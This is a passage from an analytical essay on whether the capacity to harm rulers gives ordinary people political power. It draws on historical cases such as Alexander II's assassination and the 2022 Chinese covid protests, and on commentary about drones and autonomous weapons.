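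One reader came to nearly the opposite conclusion, replying that people also enjoy power over others, often more than they enjoy being kind. North Korea's government can threaten its enemies, but its citizens cannot threaten it, and it treats them accordingly. The reader accepts that no small group will ever defeat an army, but thinks it is good that a small group can harm the powerful. On this account, ordinary people began to count in politics when a peasant could learn to shoot a knight. Their "threat-value" protected them, not their usefulness, because "you can be mining for diamonds and still be a slave".

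This reassurance is weaker than it seems, because it relies on weapons being spread among several rulers who can deter one another. A few known people with a lot to lose do meet the conditions for restraint, but their restraint protects only those who hold the weapons. Everyone else has to hope that one of the holders cares about them. Orwell's fear about the great powers applies here too.

The reader's account of history is also open to question. A July 2026 article in Small Wars Journal agrees that muskets gave ordinary people political weight, but for a different reason. Rulers needed mass armies and so had to seek public support for their wars, whereas autonomous weapons spare the public the casualties of fighting and so break the link between war and public support. UnHerd likewise holds that the force organised citizens could muster has been central to politics since the French Revolution,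 and that this age is ending. If these writers are right, citizens had bargaining power mainly because rulers needed them, and being feared may not give them the same power.

Russia's experience with dynamite suggests that vulnerable rulers may respond with repression rather than restraint. In 1881, revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb on the same day he had approved a plan to consult elected representatives on new laws. His son dropped the plan and gave the police emergency powers. The attackers did not get the terms they wanted, but this is only one case, and Jones and Olken found that killing an autocrat makes democracy more likely on average.

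Crowds have sometimes done better without weapons. In late 2022, protests against covid restrictions spread in China despite the country's vast surveillance system. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, explains that the government could not easily have suppressed them without serious consequences. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. Economic strain was also pushing it to relax them, so the protests may not have been the only cause. Still, the government knew what the crowds wanted and could satisfy them by granting it. Surveillance helped it detain or put pressure on some of the protesters afterwards, but did not remove the need to make concessions.

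### Harming and governing

*Ages of Assassination*, a blog post, predicts that people will use drones to kill members of Western elites. It expects governments to respond by clamping down on the technology, and argues that the clampdown would do a lot of damage because the parts are simple and have many other uses. The post accepts that an age of assassination would make politics much less stable, but says instability is not always bad, depending on whether the alternative is better than the status quo.

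A group that can only kill can remove an official, but it cannot choose the successor, collect a tax or settle a dispute over land. Nor can it easily control policy by threatening the successor, because other groups may make opposing threats. Suppose that two hidden groups can each kill a minister, and that one will attack if she raises the fuel tax while the other will attack if she does not. Neither choice makes her safe, so fear gives her no reason to prefer one policy to the other, only a reason to resign, hide or hire more guards. The more groups there are with conflicting demands, the more often rulers will be in her position. Vulnerable rulers can therefore be expected to bargain only if somebody first unites the people who threaten them.

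The power to harm is very useful to people who mainly want to keep others out. A cartel can make a road too dangerous for the police without running the courts, and Iran can keep tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz without governing anyone who sails there. Villagers could in principle keep a violent militia away by the same means. This is a real form of political power, but it helps people escape someone else's rule more readily than it helps them gain a share in ruling. It is also as useful to extortionists as to people defending their homes.

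One participant in the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks that even unarmed protesters gain political power from an implicit threat, because a government that shoots them risks having to hold its own country by force. The participant guesses that governments lose such struggles 5 to 20% of the time, so making concessions is often better for them than taking that risk. Drones might raise the government's chance of losing if the opposition has them, or lower it if the police do. In either case, the threat comes from a large part of the population refusing to obey, so a few people with drones cannot make it on their own.

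Armed groups that went on to govern had to build most of a government themselves. The Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) already ran ministries and courts in Idlib, so it had officials to send to Damascus when Assad fled.
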